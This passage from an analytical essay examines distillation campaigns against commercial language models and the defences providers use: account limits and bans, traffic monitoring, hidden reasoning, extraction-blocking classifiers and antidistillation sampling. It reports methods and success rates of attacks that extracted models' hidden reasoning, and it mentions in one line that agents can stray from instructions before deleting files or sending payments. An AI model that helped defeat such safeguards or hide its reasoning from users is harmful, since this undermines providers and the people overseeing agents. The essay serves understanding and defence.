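The table uses each copy's starting model as the baseline, so it isolates the effect of training on the target's answers. This training made the copies harder to recognise in every case. RoBERTa's score of 49.9% may reflect a failure to learn the task rather than perfect imitation. DistilBERT could still find differences between the same two models. The Llama judge was best at recognising the Qwen copy on questions of style and format, prompts with typos or other noise, technical subjects and coding. It did little better than chance on summaries and on questions that called for caution.

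All three adversaries were small models, and each guess used the answers to a single prompt. The definition allows q prompts, and combining evidence from several prompts can improve accuracy. DistilBERT guessed correctly about 59.8% of the time on the Qwen models. If it were equally reliable on both models' answers and its errors were independent, the majority of its guesses over 71 prompts would identify the model correctly about 95% of the time.

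## How providers limit copying

A provider that sells a model's answers can't prevent buyers from learning from them, but it can make copying harder by changing one part of the identification problem.

| What the provider changes | Defences |
|---|---|
| Number of queries | Usage limits, account bans |
| Input coverage | Refusals, detection of unusual traffic |
| Information in each answer | Withholding log-probabilities and reasoning |
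| Correctness of each answer | Deliberately altered answers |

### Fewer queries

The bounds in earlier sections count all of a copier's queries together, but a usage limit normally applies to one account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. Another reported campaign collected 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts, or about 1,150 per account. A programmer who sends 30 requests a day passes 670 in just over three weeks, so neither average would stand out unless the exchanges came in a short burst.

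Individual campaigns differ widely from these averages. Moonshot collected 3.4 million of the exchanges through hundreds of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account. A campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 sent far fewer prompts per user. OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). That is an average of four each, so a limit on each account would not have affected that traffic.

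Anthropic would have had to cap those 24,000 accounts at 67 exchanges each to cut the total from 16 million to 1.6 million. The programmer above would reach that cap on the third day. Even 1.6 million is more than five times the 280,000 questions that Griot and colleagues used to train a capable nine-billion-parameter copy. Some projects need far fewer exchanges. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples.

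How much a ban limits copying depends on how quickly it comes. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5 to replace and sends 100 requests a day. If the provider takes 30 days to ban it, the copier gets 3,000 answers, and replacing the account adds 0.17 cents to the normal price of each. If the ban comes after two hours, the copier gets about eight answers, and the added cost is 60 cents each. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week, and removes whole networks together.

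Bans have not stopped the copying, because the resellers behind many of these accounts replace them. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing copying requests with those of unrelated customers, who also lose access when the accounts are banned. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts most often came through them.

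OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the campaign. It banned the accounts, tightened sign-up, widened its network monitoring and fixed the bug that had exposed the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody broke its encryption or got into its databases. It attributes a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot, though it isn't sure that all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited security reasons for not publishing technical evidence for the attribution.

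### Narrower coverage

If a provider refuses a type of prompt, a copier gets no data on how the model would otherwise have answered. This is like identifying a system with an input signal that has no power at certain frequencies. The copy can be badly wrong in the missing range without the copier noticing. Refusals do the provider little harm when few honest customers need the topic. But the three campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, using software tools, and tasks in which the model works through many steps on its own. Anthropic regards these as Claude's most distinctive abilities, so it could hardly refuse such requests and still sell the model.

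Providers look for unusual patterns among requests that are acceptable one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send it, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are a sign of distillation. In a joint advisory from September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar monitoring, including checks on whether an account's usage fits its subscription.

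In theory, a monitor that limited every user to ordinary queries could protect a model very well. For example, a copier who chooses the switch settings can easily solve the noisy version of the light puzzle, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve it if the monitor allows only random settings.

In 2022, Ari Karchmer studied defences that only watch the queries. He required such a defence to let honest users query freely (completeness) and to stop anyone trying to copy the model (soundness). He proved that no efficient defence of this kind can meet both requirements for every model that a decision tree of moderate size can compute. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an answer.

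The proof assumes that a strong version of the noisy-parity problem is hard. This is the same kind of problem that makes random examples useless to a copier. Under that assumption, a copier can learn such a model from queries that look random and that no efficient observer can distinguish from an honest user's. A monitor that blocks these queries must therefore block honest users as well.

The theorem is about decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, so it doesn't show that anyone can copy a language model undetected. It also covers only the queries, and other evidence can identify a copier whose prompts look normal. Anthropic, for example, linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some of them to particular researchers.

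Monitoring can still limit how well a copy matches the target on rare inputs, which the theorem covers least. A copier whose queries have to resemble ordinary traffic learns mostly how the target behaves on that traffic, and can't learn rare behaviour such as the response to a trigger of three unusual tokens. Monitoring is therefore probably better at stopping a copy from matching the target on every input than at stopping it from doing common tasks well, which was the aim of the reported campaigns.

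### Less information in each answer

Providers began restricting log-probabilities after Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the last layer of each of two OpenAI models. The restrictions also make some legitimate uses harder, such as checking an API for unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues could detect such changes far more cheaply and accurately with log-probabilities than with sampled text.

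Since a copy learns more from full reasoning than from a summary, OpenAI and Anthropic now put much of their effort into protecting the reasoning. 许 describes three layers in Anthropic's system:

- **Access.** API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.
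- **Filtering.** A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- **Price.** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying, more specifically, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure therefore mainly measures reasoning, and distillers may still be collecting final answers. It also depends on Anthropic identifying the distillers, since the company can't count what undetected ones collect.

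Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% blocks many honest requests when a classifier screens a very large number of them. Suppose a million honest requests arrive along with 100 attempts to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches all 100. At a rate of 0.1%, it also blocks 1,000 honest requests, ten for every real attempt. The real ratio may be higher or lower, because Anthropic's rate is an upper limit and the number of attempts isn't public. The ban on editing past conversations has also forced some developers to update their software. 许 reports that Anthropic has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

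OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning that follows an earlier message if the caller edits that message, and classifiers check for reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that simulated attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are averages over OpenAI's internal tests (日本時事新聞).

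At those rates, an attacker would need 270 times as many attempts for each success, and every attempt risks a ban. But the tests measure resistance only to the attacks they include. 新智元 reports that six AI models acted as the attackers, and a person might think of an attack they didn't try. OpenAI described the method in the July campaign as new.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. Someone who runs an AI agent on a long task can often tell from its reasoning that it has stopped following instructions, before it deletes a file or sends a payment. If the provider hides that reasoning, the mistake may go unnoticed for longer. For people who use agents, this is the most serious drawback of the four kinds of defence, because every customer loses a safety check so that a few copiers can't collect the data. A detailed summary of the reasoning would restore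 some of the check, but it would also give copiers back some of the useful data.

### Altered answers

A provider can also return slightly wrong answers. Under the other defences, the copier still gets correct answers, so each answer brings the copy closer to the target.

A provider that adds random errors averaging zero to its model's answers does little to prevent copying, because a copier can average the errors out with more queries. A consistent error is more effective because averaging doesn't remove it. The copy reproduces the altered answers, which limits how closely it can match the original model, however many queries the copier sends.

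*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) chooses the errors to do as much harm as possible to a copy. When the target writes its reasoning, the method adjusts the probability of each possible next token z, using a score of roughly this form:

score(z) = log p(z) + λh(z)

Here p(z) is the token's original probability, h(z) is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a copy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the second would harm a copy, with h = 1. With λ = 0.1, the second token's probability rises from 40% to 42%. With λ = 1, it rises to 64%, so the target usually writes the harmful token.

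The provider doesn't know which model the copier is training, so it has to estimate h with a model of its own. The estimate could be poor if the copy starts from different weights. Honest users also read the altered text, so a large λ makes the reasoning worse for everyone. A small λ hardly affects honest users but may not affect the copy much either.

The US agencies recommend a narrower approach, in which providers subtly alter only their responses to suspected distillers. Most customers are unaffected, but this can harm a wrongly suspected customer more than a refusal would. Someone who is refused knows it and can complain or go elsewhere, but may unknowingly use a subtly wrong answer in a program or a report. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so the approach may work more often against careless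 copiers than well-organised ones.

### What less data does to a copy

When a provider limits the data that can be harvested, a copy's error grows more slowly than the data shrinks. In a noisy linear system, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, so a 99% cut in data makes it ten times as large. The effect has been much smaller in experiments on language models. Hasan's copy was only slightly less similar to its target after 500 queries than after 4,000, and in Liu's benchmark a hundredfold increase in queries didn't improve fidelity.

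These experiments used small copies and far fewer queries than the reported campaigns, so they don't show what Anthropic's cut did to any company's model. They do show that the amount of data is a poor substitute for measuring the copy itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes the same criticism of the exchange counts in the news. It notes that researchers have often seen a target's answers make a copy unexpectedly worse, and that learning how to use those answers is a research problem in itself.

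Some exchanges also help a copier more than others. Blocking 99% of the 16 million exchanges with Claude would have left 160,000, slightly more than the roughly 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek's entire campaign. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Hong and colleagues found that a related use of a target model's judgement worked better than imitating its solutions.

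Fidelity doesn't seem to have been the aim of these campaigns. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Switching makes sense for someone who wants a more capable model and can use better answers from any source. Someone trying to reproduce the old model's behaviour would have had no reason to switch, and mixing the two models' answers would have made the copy less faithful to either.

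### The dispute over the campaigns

The US agencies make the strongest claims about what the copying achieved. In their advisory, they say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

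The advisory infers the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support for the reasons above. It also says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This inconsistency makes the advisory less reliable as evidence of which data went into which model. It doesn't disprove the campaigns, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe campaigns they observed directly.

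Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. It notes that distillation is legal, is also common elsewhere, and can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, but objects to doing it without permission. Its terms forbid using Claude to train competing systems without its consent, and OpenAI's terms have a similar restriction, with some exceptions.

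At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitments. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

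Both sides could be right about different models, and the number of exchanges doesn't show which side is right about a given model. Anthropic's February report doesn't compare any of the three companies' models with Claude. A better test would check whether a suspected copy repeats Claude's particular mistakes more often than a similarly capable model whose developer never trained on Claude's answers. That would measure only how much the suspected copy resembles Claude. Measuring how much distillation contributed to its abilities would require training the same model again without the distilled data, which only the companies themselves could do.
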